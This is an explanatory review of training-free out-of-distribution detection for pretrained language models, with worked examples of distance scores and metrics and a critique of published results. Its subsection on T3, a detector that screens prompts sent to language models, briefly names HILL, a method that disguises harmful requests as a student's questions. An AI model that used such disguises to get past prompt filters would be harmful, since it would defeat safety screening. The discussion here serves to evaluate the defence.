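# Training-free out-of-distribution detection for pretrained language models using in-distribution exemplars

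## What out-of-distribution detection asks of a language model

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning system is meant to handle. For text, most detectors use a pretrained language model, a network that has learned general patterns of language from a very large body of writing, to turn each input into a vector of numbers. Many first retrain the model on the task at hand. Training-free detectors leave its weights unchanged and compare each input with stored examples of the data the system should receive. They either measure distances between vectors or, as in the 2024 method CED, join the input to selected examples and compare the resulting vectors.

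A bank's assistant might handle only a fixed set of request types, such as transfers and lost cards. If a customer asks for her account balance, a classifier limited to that set will assign her question to one of those types, perhaps with high confidence. A detector that flags the question lets the assistant abstain, ask a person for help or gather more information, which are the responses that Arora, Huang and He (2021) have in mind in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) use the pairing of transfers with balances in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* to illustrate the harder kind of case.

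### In relation to what?

In-distribution (ID) texts are those that the deployed system is meant to handle. In practice, a reference set represents them. The bank's might contain a few hundred past requests of the supported types. Out-of-distribution (OOD) texts differ from the reference data. Both terms depend on the system, so a second bank whose assistant does report balances would count the same question as ID.

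Text can be out of distribution (OOD) for a task even if similar text was in the model's pretraining data. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, therefore define in-distribution (ID) data by the downstream dataset and not by the pretraining data. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, does the same, and in one test treats non-toxic conversations as ID and toxic ones as OOD, although toxic text is not rare online. The web is also full of questions about bank balances, and pretraining may well produce a good vector for one. But the weights don't record which requests a particular bank chose to support, so the reference set has to supply that information.

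The reference set defines only what counts as in-distribution, though, and OOD inputs can differ from it in any way. Arora and colleagues argue that no detector can reasonably work for arbitrary OOD inputs without some assumption about how they will differ.

### Kinds of shift

Arora and colleagues sort OOD texts by what has changed. They assume that any representation of a text splits into two independent parts, semantic features that vary with the label and background features that have the same distribution whatever the label is. If the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, "best" is semantic and "movie" is background.

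A semantic shift changes the first part. Arora and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers, and the bank's balance question is another. A background shift changes the second part, as when a sentiment classifier built on IMDB film reviews receives book reviews from Goodreads. The words of praise stay roughly the same, but "book" replaces "movie". For the bank, an ordinary transfer request written in heavy slang would be a background shift. Real inputs often shift in both ways, and Arora and colleagues classify these by the dominant change.

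Whether a detector should flag a background shift depends on the system it serves. When Arora and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on short film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), its accuracy was 94.4% on Yelp reviews of businesses and 93.8% on SST-2 itself. Rejecting the Yelp reviews would have discarded mostly correct predictions. Arora and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may be better to adapt the model to the new domain.

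OOD inputs can also be sorted by where they come from. In a same-domain shift, the OOD texts share the source and style of the ID data but belong to new classes. Uppaal and colleagues built one by dividing the news categories of a HuffPost dataset into two disjoint groups, keeping near-synonyms such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" in the same group. In an out-of-domain shift, the OOD texts differ from the ID data in source, subject or style. In one of Uppaal and colleagues' examples, the ID data is 20NewsGroups, a topic-classification dataset, and the OOD data is RTE, a collection of sentence pairs for testing logical entailment. Liu and colleagues call the two settings near-OOD and far-OOD, and note that near-OOD inputs are typically harder to recognise.

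The two classifications partly overlap. A same-domain shift is a semantic shift in which the background stays roughly the same. An out-of-domain shift may keep the same labels, as between two sets of film reviews, or it may change both the background and the labels.

Some benchmarks consist mostly of the easy settings, which affects how their results should be read. Seven of the nine dataset pairs in Uppaal and colleagues' study combine 20NewsGroups with another dataset, usually one built for a different task, such as entailment or translation. Arora and colleagues had deliberately excluded such changes of task from their earlier study, because they reasoned that users mostly know what a system is for. A customer of the bank, for example, is far more likely to ask about her balance than to submit a pair of sentences for an entailment test.

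### From a text to an embedding

An embedding is the vector a model computes to represent a text. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. Each layer then updates every vector using other vectors from the same text. Every layer still produces one vector per token, so a detector that needs one vector per text must use a rule to reduce these to one, which is called pooling.

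First-token pooling uses the vector at the start of the text. It suits encoder models such as RoBERTa, in which every position draws on every other, so the vector at a special marker at the beginning can contain information about the whole text. Uppaal and colleagues take this vector from the second-to-last layer.

The same choice would fail in a decoder model such as LLaMA, which predicts text from left to right. The vector at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones, so a marker at the very start would have the same vector for every text. Liu and colleagues instead use the vector at the last token, the only position with access to the entire input. If the customer ends her question with a question mark, the vector at the question mark represents the question. The model learned to use that vector for predicting the next token, and Liu and colleagues caution that this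 specialisation could affect detection.

Mean pooling averages the vectors of all tokens and works with either architecture. When Uppaal and colleagues used it in place of the first-token vector on RoBERTa, detection on their seven 20NewsGroups pairs barely changed. Those pairs are the easy ones, so the result does not show how much pooling matters for a same-domain shift.

### Two distances

Distance-based detection relies on the assumption that OOD texts lie farther from the reference embeddings than ID texts do. Score-based detectors instead use output probabilities or logits to compute softmax confidence, energy or likelihood ratios. Two distances are common in the literature.

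The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding lies from the centre of the nearest class, in units that depend on how widely the reference data spread in each direction. Write $h(x)$ for the embedding of text $x$, $\mu_c$ for the mean embedding of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the ID embeddings around their class means. The squared distance to the nearest class is

$$d_M(x) = \min_c \,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c).$$

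A large value marks an input as anomalous. Uppaal and colleagues print this expression as a score without a minus sign, but their decision rule accepts inputs with high scores, so the score needs a minus sign.

Suppose the bank's embeddings had two dimensions instead of hundreds. Four transfer requests are at (2, 5), (6, 5), (4, 4) and (4, 6), with mean (4, 5). Four lost-card requests are at (6, 1), (10, 1), (8, 0) and (8, 2), with mean (8, 1). The squared deviation from the class mean, averaged over all eight points, is 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, and the two directions are uncorrelated. The inverse covariance matrix therefore weights squared horizontal gaps by 0.5 and squared vertical gaps by 2.

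Three new requests arrive. Request A, at (7, 5), is three units to the right of the transfer mean and scores 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. Its distance from the lost-card mean is 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 16 = 32.5, so the transfer class is nearer. Request B, at (4, 8), is three units above the transfer mean and scores 2 × 9 = 18. A and B are the same straight-line distance from that mean, but B is more unusual because the reference requests vary less vertically than horizontally. Request C, at (−4, 3), scores 0.5 × 64 + 2 × 4 = 40.

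The k-nearest-neighbour distance drops the class means and the covariance. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, first scale every embedding to length one, $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, and then measure the ordinary distance from the input to its $k$-th closest reference embedding:

$$r_k(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert .$$

Request A has length √74, about 8.60, and becomes (0.814, 0.581). Its closest neighbour is the transfer request at (6, 5), which becomes (0.768, 0.640), and the gap between them is 0.074. The same steps for the other requests give these values:

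| New request | Mahalanobis (squared) | Nearest neighbour, k = 1 | Nearest neighbour, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (7, 5) | 4.5 | 0.074 | 0.165 |
| B (4, 8) | 18 | 0.083 | 0.124 |
| C (−4, 3) | 40 | 1.217 | 1.374 |

C is far out in every column, but the columns differ on A and B. B looks much stranger than A by Mahalanobis distance, slightly stranger with one neighbour, and less strange with two. Part of the disagreement comes from the scaling, which discards a vector's length and keeps only its direction. The rest comes from the choice of $k$, the number of neighbours.

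Sun and colleagues prefer nearest-neighbour distance because the Mahalanobis approach models each class as Gaussian, and the image-classifier embeddings they examined failed a statistical test for normality. Using nearest neighbours also avoids inverting a covariance matrix, which can be numerically unstable. When there are fewer reference texts than embedding dimensions, the matrix has no inverse unless it is corrected; Saghir adds 0.001 to each diagonal entry before inverting. However, the nearest-neighbour detector has to store every reference embedding and search through them for each new input.

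### AUROC and FPR95

A distance only ranks inputs, so the bank needs a threshold to act on it. The common practice is to choose one that accepts a high share of ID data, often 95%. For nearest neighbours, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes computing the distance for each of the $n$ reference points, sorting the distances from smallest to largest, and taking the one in position $n(1-\alpha)$ as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated error rate. With 200 reference requests and a 5% error rate, the threshold is the 190th smallest distance. Choosing the threshold this way requires no OOD examples.

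Researchers need OOD examples to compare detectors, and they mostly report AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more anomalous score than a random ID input, with ties counting one half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a lower value means that the detector tends to score ID inputs as more anomalous than OOD inputs. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

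Suppose twenty ID requests have anomaly scores of 1 through 20, and five OOD requests have scores of 5.5, 16, 19.5, 24 and 30. This gives 100 pairs of one ID and one OOD request. The OOD request at 5.5 outranks five ID requests. The one at 16 outranks fifteen and ties with one, which counts as 15.5. The other three outrank 19, 20 and 20. The total is 79.5 out of 100, so the AUROC is 0.795. To compute FPR95, we set the threshold at 19, which accepts nineteen of the twenty ID requests, or 95%. Two of the five OOD requests, at 5.5 and 16, fall below that threshold, so FPR95 is 40%.

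AUROC and FPR95 can favour different detectors, because AUROC averages over all thresholds and FPR95 is measured at only one. In an image experiment by Sun and colleagues, maximum softmax probability had a better average AUROC than Mahalanobis distance (90.9% against 86.5%) but a much worse FPR95 (57.7% against 37.9%). An operator who intends to accept 95% of legitimate inputs would choose Mahalanobis distance, despite its lower AUROC.

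Papers use similar names for different metrics, so readers can't safely compare figures across papers without checking which group the 95% refers to. For their "false alarm rate at 95% recall", or FAR95, Arora and colleagues fix the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, then count how many ID inputs it wrongly flags. In the toy list, catching at least 95% of five OOD requests means catching all five, so the threshold must drop to 5.5. The detector then flags fifteen of the twenty ID requests, giving a FAR95 of 75%, while the FPR95 for the same scores is 40%. Liu and colleagues use almost the same label, FAR@95, but treat OOD as the negative class, which makes their figure equivalent to FPR95.

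### What training-free leaves in place

A training-free detector doesn't update the model's weights. Uppaal and colleagues call this "zero-shot", which they define in a footnote as using no data, ID or OOD, to update the model's parameters. The term can mislead, because their Mahalanobis detector still estimates its class means and covariance from ID embeddings, and the 20NewsGroups training split they list holds 11,314 texts. The class means also require labels. A bank that never sorted its old requests by type could instead run the nearest-neighbour version on the same frozen model, or use a single mean for all the requests.

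The user must also choose the layer, the pooling rule, the threshold and, for nearest-neighbour methods, the number of neighbours $k$. Sun and colleagues tried ten values of $k$ between 1 and 5,000 and used validation to choose 50 for one image dataset and 200 for another. Uppaal and colleagues found $k = 1$ consistently best for their texts, so a value tuned on one dataset may not suit another.

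Tuning can also introduce labelled anomalies, even when no weights are updated. Saghir used labelled development examples to help select nine of 21 candidate features of a frozen model's internal representations, and separately tested how much that selection affected the results. He also points out that a method is semi-supervised if it uses labelled validation data to decide whether large or small distances count as anomalous. To tune a detector this way, the bank would have to collect balance questions before the detector had flagged any.

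## The view that distances in a frozen model are enough

The simplest training-free detectors use only distances between embeddings. Before 2023, researchers usually fine-tuned the language model on the ID data first, because they expected the adapted embeddings to suit that data better. Uppaal and colleagues found that fine-tuning made detection worse, often by a lot, when the OOD texts came from another dataset.

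### RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning

Uppaal and colleagues used the smaller ("base") version of RoBERTa. They added an eighth pair to the seven out-of-domain pairs built on 20NewsGroups. It set IMDB film reviews against SST-2 film reviews, which have the same two labels. They measured Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances on the frozen model and on copies they had fine-tuned for ten epochs (passes through the ID data).

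They compared three ways of fine-tuning. Cross-entropy training teaches the model to give the correct class a high probability. Task-adaptive pretraining first continues the model's original training task, predicting hidden words, on the ID texts and then applies cross-entropy. Supervised contrastive training pulls texts of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, and they combined it with cross-entropy.

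The table gives FPR95. Its last column shows the best result from the three fine-tuned models when scored with Mahalanobis distance, which worked better than nearest neighbours for all three.

| ID data | OOD data | Frozen, nearest neighbour | Frozen, Mahalanobis | Best fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20NewsGroups | SST-2 (film reviews) | 0% | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20NewsGroups | MNLI (entailment) | 0% | 0% | 15.6% |
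| 20NewsGroups | RTE (entailment) | 0% | 0% | 24.8% |
| 20NewsGroups | IMDB (film reviews) | 1.9% | 1.2% | 15.0% |
| 20NewsGroups | Multi30K (image captions) | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| 20NewsGroups | HuffPost news | 0% | 0% | 21.9% |
| 20NewsGroups | CLINC150 (requests to an assistant) | 0% | 0% | 18.9% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 21.0% | 0.4% | 61.8% |

With RTE as the OOD data, the frozen detector misclassified none of the entailment pairs as in-distribution, while the best fine-tuned model misclassified about a quarter.

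Fine-tuning sometimes did less damage. Uppaal and colleagues also ran an earlier contrastive method by Zhou and colleagues. With Mahalanobis distance, it let through only 0.5% of both Multi30K and CLINC150, but 31.2% of RTE and 38.3% of the HuffPost news, so an operator could not have relied on it without knowing what kind of OOD text to expect.

The film-review result is harder to interpret than the others. It depends heavily on the choice of distance, and the two datasets also differ in text length, which could account for some of the separation. Flagging nearly every SST-2 review might also discard predictions that are mostly correct, as with the Yelp reviews in Arora and colleagues' experiment.

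### One cluster per domain

Uppaal and colleagues attribute the frozen model's success to the way it places a whole dataset in one tight cluster, separate from the clusters of other datasets. In the frozen model, the centres of the twenty topic classes in 20NewsGroups are on average only 1.5 degrees apart, while a typical post lies 4.3 degrees from the centre of its own class, so the classes overlap almost completely. A post about hockey and a post about cryptography get nearly the same embedding, while a sentence pair from an entailment dataset gets a clearly different one. This suits a detector that only has to recognise newsgroup posts as a group.

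Fine-tuning splits the cluster by class. After one epoch of cross-entropy training, the class centres are about 90 degrees apart, and a typical post lies about 20 degrees from the centre of its own class. A classifier needs those gaps, but an entailment pair belongs to none of the twenty topics, and the fine-tuned model still maps it towards the classes it most resembles. Uppaal and colleagues argue that it lands somewhere between them, where its distance to the nearest class is no longer so unusual.

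The effect of $k$, the number of neighbours, fits this account. In the fine-tuned models, nearest-neighbour detection stayed strong until $k$ reached the size of a class, between 400 and 600 posts. Beyond that, even an ID post's $k$-th neighbour is in another class, so the distance to it jumps and starts to resemble that of an OOD text. Detection with the frozen model did not get worse in this way, as one would expect if the model has no class clusters.

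Uppaal and colleagues also measured the average angular gap between ID and OOD texts, and these results fit less well. With RTE as the OOD data, the gap grew from 26.6 to 29.7 degrees over ten epochs of cross-entropy training, while detection got worse. Evidently the average gap alone doesn't determine how well detection works. A minority of entailment pairs landing close to a class could raise FPR95 even as the average pair moved away, though this can't be confirmed from the published averages.

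### What more training costs

Detection kept getting worse as fine-tuning continued. With task-adaptive pretraining and RTE as the OOD data, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell from 95.5% after one epoch to 91.9% after ten, and FPR95 rose from 23.9% to 35.2%. Fine-tuning did improve the model's accuracy on the newsgroup topics, from 80.7% to 86.1%.

After the first epoch, nine more epochs of cross-entropy training raised accuracy on the IMDB film reviews only from 93.8% to 93.9%, while FPR95 on SST-2 rose from 25.4% to 61.8%.

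Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping fine-tuning early. This limits the damage to detection, but on RTE most of it came in the first epoch, when FPR95 rose from 0% to between 18% and 24%, depending on the training objective. The frozen model also cannot replace the fine-tuned classifier. Its accuracy on the twenty newsgroup topics was 5.3%, about the same as guessing. Training only a new output layer on frozen weights reached about 61% after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning.

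An operator such as the bank could fine-tune one copy of the model to sort requests and keep an untouched copy to screen them, though each request would then go through both models. This works only for shifts that the frozen model detects well, and on the one same-domain pair that Uppaal and colleagues tested, the fine-tuned models were better at detection.

### LLaMA and the shape of the embedding space

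RoBERTa is a small encoder by current standards. Liu and colleagues repeated the frozen test on Meta's LLaMA models, at four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. They used Mahalanobis distance and cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two embeddings. Cosine distance puts neighbours in the same order as the scaled nearest-neighbour distance, because the squared straight-line distance between two embeddings of length one is $2(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them.

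The result held for LLaMA on out-of-domain shifts. With either SST-2 or 20NewsGroups as the ID data, every LLaMA size reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 and an FPR95 of at most 0.9% with both distances. The choice of model still mattered when SST-2 was the ID data. Liu and colleagues found that frozen RoBERTa-large had an FPR95 of 15.2% with Mahalanobis distance and 41.4% with cosine distance, compared with 0% and 0.6% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. RoBERTa's near-perfect record is therefore partly due to the use of 20NewsGroups, on which both models did almost equally well.

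Liu and colleagues also tested same-domain shifts by splitting the banking requests in CLINC150, and separately the travel requests, into ID and OOD classes. This is close to what the bank in the running example needs, and the frozen models did much worse on it. With Mahalanobis distance, the 7-billion-parameter model let through 56.8% of the OOD banking requests and the 65-billion-parameter model 25.5%. Cosine distance lowered the largest model's rate to 20.0% on banking and 7.6% on travel.

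Liu and colleagues conclude that detection improves with scale, but most of the trend comes from their largest model. On banking requests, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 0.896 at 7 billion parameters, 0.905 at 13 billion, 0.895 at 30 billion and 0.951 for the largest model.

They explain the success of cosine distance by isotropy, the property of embeddings that spread evenly over all directions. The BERT family, which includes RoBERTa, tends to pack its embeddings into a narrow cone, and this leaves cosine distance little room to tell them apart. To measure the packing, they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of different sentences:

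$$\text{anisotropy} = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\left|\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos\big(z(x_i),z(x_j)\big)\right| .$$

Here $z(x_i)$ is the last-layer embedding of sentence $i$, and $n$ is the number of sentences. The value would be near 0 if the embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, and 1 if they all pointed in the same direction. On the CLINC150 data, RoBERTa-large scored about 0.999 and LLaMA-7B between 0.47 and 0.55. A cosine of 0.999 is an angle of less than three degrees, and a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. So LLaMA's embeddings are far less bunched than RoBERTa's, but calling them "isotropic" is an overstatement, since the embeddings of two random sentences still point in broadly similar directions.

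The SST-2 results give some support to the explanation. Mahalanobis distance adjusts for the spread in each direction, so a narrow cone should hurt it less than it hurts cosine distance. Switching from RoBERTa-large to LLaMA-7B did raise the AUROC more for cosine distance (from 0.919 to 0.990) than for Mahalanobis distance (from 0.971 to 0.991).

Isotropy can't be a requirement, however. With 20NewsGroups as the ID data, cosine distance reached an AUROC of 0.998 on RoBERTa-large. Uppaal and colleagues' frozen RoBERTa also detected other datasets perfectly, even though its embeddings of the newsgroup posts were within a few degrees of one another. Detection requires a gap between ID and OOD texts that is large compared with the spread of the ID texts, and a narrow cone can contain such a gap. RoBERTa and LLaMA also differ in size, architecture and pretraining, any of which might explain LLaMA's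 advantage. On the frozen LLaMA models, cosine distance had the higher AUROC in only four of the eight same-domain comparisons, all with the two largest models, and Mahalanobis distance was ahead in the other four.

The LLaMA experiments qualify the claim that fine-tuning harms detection. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA with a classifier in place of its output layer, distance-based detection deteriorated, much as it had for RoBERTa. When they instead trained the model to write out the class name as text, the decline largely disappeared. LLaMA-7B fine-tuned this way on all of SST-2 had an FPR95 of 0.4% with Mahalanobis distance. In their plots, the ID texts still split into class clusters, but the OOD texts remained separate from them. Fine-tuning can therefore split a domain into classes without OOD texts falling between the clusters. The frozen model's advantage may hold only over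 models fine-tuned with a classifier.

### The cost of storing everything

The storage that nearest-neighbour detection needs is manageable for a bank of a few hundred requests but becomes a burden with millions. Gulati, Dong and colleagues (2024) replace the stored texts with a much smaller set of cluster centres in *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression*.

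Gulati and colleagues approximate each text as a weighted mixture of several nearby centres, with no negative weights, whereas ordinary clustering assigns each text to one centre. They alternate between finding the best weights for the current centres and moving the centres to reduce the remaining error. They score a new text based on how badly the nearby centres reconstruct it. A further version removes centres that few texts use during fitting, so the user need not choose the exact number of centres in advance.

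They report up to 87% less storage and up to eleven times faster detection. In seven test settings built from 20NewsGroups, CLINC150 and a set of banking requests, the compressed detector scored within one point of the full nearest-neighbour search, and slightly ahead of it in five, so storage is a weak objection to relying on distances.

### *Trust The Typical*: typical prompts as safe prompts

A single distance gives little information about a text's surroundings. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes those surroundings in more detail, still with frozen models and stored examples. Its detector, T3, screens prompts to language models. T3 treats safe prompts as ID and harmful ones as OOD, so it can be built without collecting harmful examples.

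T3 begins with three frozen text encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) and about 40,000 reference prompts from public collections of instructions to assistants. Around each reference prompt it draws a ball that just reaches the prompt's $k$-th nearest neighbour among the references. It also draws a ball around each new prompt, but this one reaches to the $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other *new* prompts in the batch. With $m$ reference prompts, each new prompt gets four measures from each encoder:

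- Precision is 1 if the new prompt falls inside at least one reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of reference balls that contain the new prompt, divided by $km$.
- Recall is the share of reference prompts that fall inside the new prompt's own ball.
- Coverage is 1 if that ball contains any reference prompt at all, and 0 otherwise.

Ganguly and colleagues use three encoders to get twelve numbers per prompt, then fit a density model to the numbers from safe prompts. The model is either a Gaussian mixture (a sum of bell-shaped distributions) or a one-class support vector machine (which draws a boundary around the safe data). A prompt with an unusual combination of numbers gets a high anomaly score.

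A new prompt's recall and coverage depend on the other new prompts that arrive with it, as a small example on a line shows. Let the reference prompts be at 1, 2, 3 and 4, with $k = 1$, so every reference ball has radius 1. A new prompt at 2.4 lies inside the balls around 2 and 3, which gives it a precision of 1 and a density of 2/4. A new prompt at 9 lies inside none and gets 0 for both. If the prompt at 9 arrives with one at 2.4 and one at 9.5, its nearest companion is 0.5 away. Its ball then contains no reference prompts, and its recall and coverage are both 0. If it arrives with only the prompt at 2.4, its ball has radius 6.6 and contains the references at 3 and 4, so its recall is 0.5 and its coverage is 1.

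#### Headline results

With the support vector machine, T3 had an AUROC of 0.994 and an FPR95 of 2.0% on OffensEval, a collection of offensive social-media posts. On Davidson, a hate-speech collection, the values were 0.991 and 3.5%. AUROC exceeded 0.995 on prompts that break policies for code or human resources, and it ranged from 0.977 to 0.982 across fourteen languages on one multilingual toxicity benchmark. A reference set of about 1,000 prompts was enough to bring AUROC to roughly 0.9.

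Ganguly and colleagues compare the first two FPR95 values with 75.2% and 61.7% for "the best baseline", a safety classifier called DuoGuard, but their results table includes stronger baselines. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity filter, had an FPR95 of 51.7% on OffensEval and 10.7% on Davidson. On a third benchmark, Civil Comments, it beat T3, with 14.1% against T3's 17.2%. T3's lead over Perspective API is still very large on OffensEval, but it is about threefold on Davidson.

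T3 was much weaker on harmful requests phrased as ordinary prompts. Its FPR95 was 15.8% on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, but its better variant had an FPR95 of 78.5% on BeaverTails and 81.4% on XSTest, two other safety benchmarks. DuoGuard had a higher AUROC than T3 on both of these.

#### Which errors does FPR95 count?

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of safe prompts that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful ones. This reverses the usual definition and matches Arora and colleagues' FAR95.

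The published numbers, however, seem to follow the usual definition. Ganguly and colleagues tested 1,500 safe and 600 toxic prompts for OR-Bench, a benchmark of safe prompts that models tend to refuse wrongly, and report an FPR95 of 22.17% for the Gaussian-mixture version. That matches 133 of the 600 toxic prompts, while no whole number of the 1,500 safe prompts rounds to 22.17%. They also tested 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts for HILL, a method that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions, and report 4.35%. That matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts, and again no whole number of the safe prompts fits.

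If the other tables work the same way, the 2.0% on OffensEval is the share of offensive posts that T3 missed, at a threshold set to wrongly flag about 5% of safe prompts. That would still be a strong result, but it would not support the claim that T3 reduces false alarms by up to forty times, or that it cuts wrongful refusals on OR-Bench by 75%, because the percentages would be rates of missed harmful prompts.

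#### Help from the rest of the batch

Recall and coverage use the other prompts in the test batch, so T3 does not judge each input on its own against stored examples. Ganguly and colleagues measured how much this contributes. With all four measures, FPR95 was between 0.1% and 1.6% on the benchmarks in that experiment. With only precision and density, which need no batch, it was between 20.8% and 34.9%. (These values are comparable only with one another, since the main results give T3 at least 16.7% on RealToxicityPrompts, one of the benchmarks that appear in both.)

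The mathematics behind the method also concerns whole batches. Suppose that the $n$ new prompts come from the same distribution as the references. Take one new prompt and rank its distances to the other $n-1$ new prompts and to one reference prompt. By symmetry, the reference prompt is equally likely to have any of the $n$ ranks, so it falls inside the ball with probability $k/n$. This is the expected recall for safe prompts. For harmful prompts, Ganguly and colleagues show that as both samples grow, average coverage approaches

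$$1-\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda k\, r(y)}\big],$$

where $\lambda$ is the ratio of reference prompts to new prompts, and $r(y)$ is the density of safe prompts at $y$ divided by that of harmful ones. The expectation is over harmful prompts. Coverage is highest when the two distributions match, which makes a low average a sign of a shift.

This guarantee concerns averages over large batches and does not give an operator a rule for classifying a single prompt. It also weakens when the batch is small. As $\lambda$ grows, coverage approaches 1 for both safe and harmful prompts wherever safe prompts have some density, so it distinguishes them less well. A benchmark run supplies hundreds or thousands of harmful prompts at once. In live use, a harmful prompt may arrive among harmless ones, or alone with no batch neighbours.

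Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, a system for serving language models, where it checked batches of 32 partial outputs and slowed generation by 1.5% to 6%. Those tests measured speed, and the detection results come from the benchmark runs, so neither establishes how accurate T3 would be on small mixed batches.

#### Safe and harmful texts from different places

In most of the tests, safe and harmful texts also come from different datasets. The safe ones are instructions to an assistant, and the harmful ones in OffensEval are social-media posts. A detector could separate the two by format without detecting harm. Harmless posts from the same source would be a useful control. If T3 flagged those as often as the offensive ones, the benchmark would be measuring domain shift.

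A difference in source doesn't make the task easy for every detector. Ganguly and colleagues ran plain nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distances on the same benchmarks. Nearest neighbours reached an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.84 on the six toxicity sets, with FPR95 above 80% on all of them. On BeaverTails its AUROC was 0.22, so it usually ranked harmful prompts as more typical than held-out safe ones. The near-perfect separation that Uppaal and colleagues saw between datasets did not hold for this varied collection of instructions. T3 without its batch measures did much better than these plain distances typically do, so richer neighbourhood measures from several encoders may well themselves improve detection.

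Two experiments keep the source more nearly constant, with different results. On OR-Bench, which supplies the reference prompts, the safe test prompts and the toxic prompts, T3 had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93. On Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, which pairs a preferred response with a rejected one, no detector, including T3, did much better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues blame the reference data, because the preferred responses contain a lot of toxic text and often differ from the rejected ones by only a few words. Yet their appendix lists hh-rlhf as one of four sources for the "safe" prompts in the main toxicity tests. The main text names only the other three and states that the reference data contains nothing harmful. If the appendix is right, the reference set was less clean than the method assumes.

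## The view that exemplars should be combined with the input

Plain distances do worst on same-domain shifts, which matter most to the bank. A frozen model tends to give balance questions and transfer requests overlapping embeddings, so distance does little to separate them.

CED is meant to get more information out of the same frozen model. It relies on the assumption that two texts with similar embeddings can still produce different embeddings when the model reads each of them together with the same third text. It therefore joins the balance question and a known transfer request separately to the same stored request, then compares the embeddings of the two combined texts.

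The idea comes from an earlier detector, MixDiff. Hoyoon Byun and Kyungwoo Song worked on both MixDiff and CED, but the first author was Heeyoung Lee on MixDiff and Hakyung Lee on CED.

### MixDiff: disturb both, then compare

Heeyoung Lee, Byun and colleagues (2024) introduced MixDiff in *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments*. They designed it for people who can access a model only through a remote interface. These users see the model's output probabilities but not its embeddings or weights. The probabilities can be misleading because classifiers are sometimes very confident about OOD inputs.

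They guessed that the features behind such a mistake are brittle. In one of their illustrations, a classifier is confident that a photo of a train shows a bus. Blending a photo of a camel into it removes most of the evidence for "bus". A photo of a real bus keeps much more of that evidence when blended with the same camel photo.

They checked this with class activation maps, which show which regions of an image contribute to a given class. They took OOD images that the classifier had accepted with high confidence, blended each one with a random ID image, and compared the maps before and after. The map for the wrongly predicted class tended to change more than the map for the image's true class.

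MixDiff turns this into a score in four steps:

1. The classifier predicts a class for the new input, and MixDiff picks $M$ labelled exemplars of that class.
2. It mixes the input with $N$ auxiliary examples, in $R$ different proportions. It mixes every exemplar with the same auxiliaries in the same proportions.
3. It computes an uncertainty score, such as entropy, from the classifier's output for each mixture. For the exemplars, it averages the $M$ outputs before computing the score.
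4. It subtracts the exemplars' score from the input's score for each auxiliary and proportion, then averages the differences.

If $s_{ir}$ is the input's score with auxiliary $i$ and proportion $r$, and $s^*_{ir}$ is the exemplars' score, the result is

$$\text{MixDiff}(t)=\frac{1}{RN}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(s_{ir}-s^*_{ir}\big).$$

MixDiff multiplies this by a constant $\gamma$ and adds the result to an existing detector's score for the unperturbed input, so it corrects that detector instead of replacing it.

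Suppose the bank's classifier gives both the balance question and a genuine transfer request a probability of 0.90 for the transfer class. If the anomaly score is the negative of the highest probability, both score −0.90. The bank then joins the same lost-card report to each of them and to a stored transfer request. The highest probability falls to 0.55 for the balance question, 0.79 for the genuine request and 0.80 for the stored one. The MixDiff term is −0.55 + 0.80 = 0.25 for the balance question and −0.79 + 0.80 = 0.01 for the genuine request. With $\gamma = 1$, the final scores are −0.65 and −0.89, so the balance question now ranks as more anomalous.

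#### Does the comparison matter?

Most of the evidence for MixDiff comes from images. Heeyoung Lee and colleagues used a frozen CLIP model, which classifies an image by matching it to short descriptions of the classes. Across five benchmarks, MixDiff raised the average AUROC of entropy from 0.891 to 0.899. The average was 0.890 when they perturbed the input without comparing it with exemplars, and also when they compared it with ID exemplars chosen at random instead of from the predicted class. The whole of this small gain therefore depended on comparing the input with similar exemplars.

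The choice of auxiliaries hardly mattered in the same experiment. Other images from the test batch, random ID images and further exemplars of the predicted class all gave averages between 0.897 and 0.899.

MixDiff helped more when the classifier had misclassified more of the ID images. AUROC rose from 0.857 to 0.891 on test sets where the classifier had misclassified a quarter of them, and from 0.652 to 0.721 where it had misclassified all of them. This fits the idea that mixing exposes weak evidence, because the ordinary score is least reliable on misclassified ID images.

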